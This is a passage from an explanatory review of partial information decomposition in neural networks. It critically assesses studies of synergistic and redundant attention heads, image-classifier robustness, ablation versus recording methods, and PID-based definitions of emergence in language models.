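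In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the middle layers ranked as most synergistic and the early and late layers as most redundant. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite in an analysis of its experts (sub-networks that the model switches between) instead of its heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so it isn't built into the architecture. The ranking is relative, so every model has a most synergistic quarter of its heads, even if their synergy is tiny.

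The target in these calculations is the heads' own future activity, not the model's answer. If two heads jointly determined an answer through the direction of their output vectors while the vectors' lengths stayed constant, the method would find no synergy. It could also find synergy between two heads whose activity follows a jointly predictable pattern that later layers ignore. Ablation is therefore needed to test whether this synergy affects the model's behaviour.

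Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in two ways. They switched off heads in order from the most synergistic down, which changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching them off in random order. They also added noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads, which reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. Accuracy fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

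In a further experiment, they trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half or the more redundant half. With supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference.

So the ranking predicts how much damage removing a large group of heads does. Synergy may not be the reason, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. If middle layers matter more for these tasks, the results would look the same. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. Comparing the ranking with ordinary leave-one-out scores would show whether it adds anything to them.

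The result for redundant heads is also puzzling if redundancy means having a backup. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say the damage was small because redundancy makes a system robust. But copies protect a network only while at least one survives, and this test disrupted many of the most redundant heads at once. If those heads had been each other's only backups for something the task needed, the damage should have been large. They may have had backups elsewhere, or the task may not have needed those heads.

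The group tests also don't show that the heads in a synergistic pair depend on each other. To show that, a researcher would have to ablate the heads in each pair separately and together, then check whether pairs with more synergy in the recordings behave more like AND gates.

### Redundant triples of heads

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ran BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 school mathematics problems and recorded which token each head attended to most. He then calculated the interaction information, which is synergy minus redundancy, of triples of heads in the same layer. It was negative for every triple, meaning that redundancy exceeded synergy.

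This is compatible with the synergistic core, because the two studies measure different things. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues record how active pairs of heads are over time, while Bouchaffra compares where three heads attend across problems. For GPT-2 and BERT, he used only the first layer, where the other study also found mostly redundancy. Neither measure has the model's output as its target.

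There is also good reason to doubt that the triples are redundant. In BERT, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the largest value that 500 problems can produce. A pair reaches this value when each head's record is different for every problem. Each head's record then appears to determine the other's, even if the two heads are unrelated.

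This also explains the values for triples. If every record is unique, all the entropies equal 6.215, so every triple has an interaction information of −6.215. If one head has somewhat repetitive records, the triple's value is minus that head's entropy. In GPT-2, head 1 of the first layer had such records. Pairs that included it had values of about 5.4, and the triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 had a value of −5.403. Shuffling one head's records among the problems would show whether these numbers are evidence of redundancy.

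Bouchaffra also tested pruning heads by score. Removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. When he removed 12% of heads or fewer, random choices sometimes did better. The pruning score leaves out the triples, so its success doesn't support the claim about them. The score adds a head's own entropy to half its mutual information with every other head, so heads that overlap with others score higher, whereas a rule for discarding redundant heads would score them lower.

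### Redundancy and robustness in image networks

If redundancy provides backups, networks with more of it should cope better with damage. *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) examines this in six image classifiers. The sources were pairs of neurons near the end of each network, and the target was the correct label, so this PID concerns the task. The researchers measured the atoms on clean images and tested the networks on images with noise, blur, snow, fog and other defects.

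Networks in which redundancy made up a larger share of total information varied less in accuracy across conditions. The ranking was perfect on both datasets; for each dataset, this would happen by chance about once in 360 times. Higher synergy was associated with greater variation, but less consistently.

The comparison covers only six networks, which differ in many other ways. The two that combined high redundancy with low synergy, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, both have connections that skip layers, which might make a network stable for reasons unrelated to redundancy or synergy. Accuracy can also be steady without being high, since a network that performs equally poorly in all conditions varies little. Average accuracy on the damaged images was associated with unique information instead.

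The definition of redundancy matters here too. The study defines it as the smaller of the two neurons' standalone scores. This measure compares how much information each neuron carries, not whether they carry the same information. Ablating the neurons would show whether those in a redundant pair can replace each other, but the researchers damaged the images instead.

### Why recordings and ablations can disagree

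Recorded activity can make removing a component look more or less harmful than it is. As with COPY, two heads may carry the same signal while later layers read only one of them, so ablating that one does damage even though the recorded activity looks redundant.

Some backup heads contribute little until another head fails. The circuit for the Mary and John task includes heads called backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers fail. Recordings of normal runs will show little redundancy between such a head and the one it backs up. Researchers have to ablate the main head to see the substitution, and ablate both heads together to see how much the model depends on the pair.

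Recordings are still useful for deciding what to ablate. Scanning all pairs requires only ordinary runs of the model, whereas ablating every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 ablations. Evidence from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that ranking parts by their activity is better than choosing them at random. But by the PID equations, parts with high synergy about the output also have high leave-one-out scores, so an auditor who looks for synergy will be led to parts that leave-one-out should find anyway. To find what leave-one-out misses, the auditor should look for redundancy and then ablate the suspected copies together.

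### Should claims of emergence rest on PID?

AI researchers often call a capability emergent when a system can do something that its parts cannot. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. They propose calling behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, and synergy inside language models is one of their main examples. (Rosas also co-authored the synergistic core study.) Unlike a popular alternative, this PID criterion doesn't require an ability to appear suddenly as models grow. Such jumps can come from the way researchers score the test.

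One of their tests can be run without a full decomposition. Let V be a summary of the whole system, such as a team's total error, and let X1 to Xn be the states of its parts. The test calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xk now; V later)

A positive Ψ means that the whole predicts its own future better than the parts' separate contributions added together. If V is the XOR of two parts and never changes, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. It is also 1 bit for doubled XOR, so the test can detect dependencies that leave-one-out misses. But redundancy can hide synergy, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. If V also included a second lasting bit that all four parts of doubled XOR carried, Ψ would be 2 − 4 = −2 bits, although the synergy would still be there.

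They also apply the criterion to groups of language models. In one experiment, ten agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The tests detected synergy about the group's error. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, which suggests that a team needs both different roles and a common aim.

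In another example, people did better with an AI's help even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. On the hardest of these, people alone also did badly, so neither source had much information to contribute on its own, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the improvement to synergy. This reasoning is attractive because it barely depends on how redundancy is defined. But they also count as synergy any knowledge that the AI merely prompts a person to recall, and not everyone would call that emergence.

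In general, though, the definition of redundancy does matter. The studies they rely on mostly set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two standalone scores. Riedl and Rosas note that this is an upper limit on redundancy. By the PID equations, it therefore also gives an upper limit on synergy, which favors a finding of emergence. For the two-bit copy, this definition gives 1 bit of synergy, while some others give none. A cautious researcher would claim emergence only where synergy exceeds redundancy, because that comparison doesn't depend on the definition.

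The criterion is also easy to meet. Even the lender's AND rule meets it if no atom is negative, yet few people would call that rule emergent. The criterion works better as a minimum requirement for emergence, as Riedl and Rosas first state it, than as proof.

They answer critics who prefer simpler measures by saying that PID needn't replace those measures, because its main value is to clarify what each one captures. This defence is reasonable, and it exposes a gap in the evidence about language models. The criterion requires synergistic information about task outcomes, while the synergistic core consists of heads whose activity levels jointly predict their own next levels. Ablation shows that those heads matter to the task, but not that they matter jointly. Researchers could test this directly by ablating random sets of heads and making the model's answer the target of the PID. For ten heads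 of GPT-2, Aghilar and colleagues' 1,024 runs already contain most of the data.
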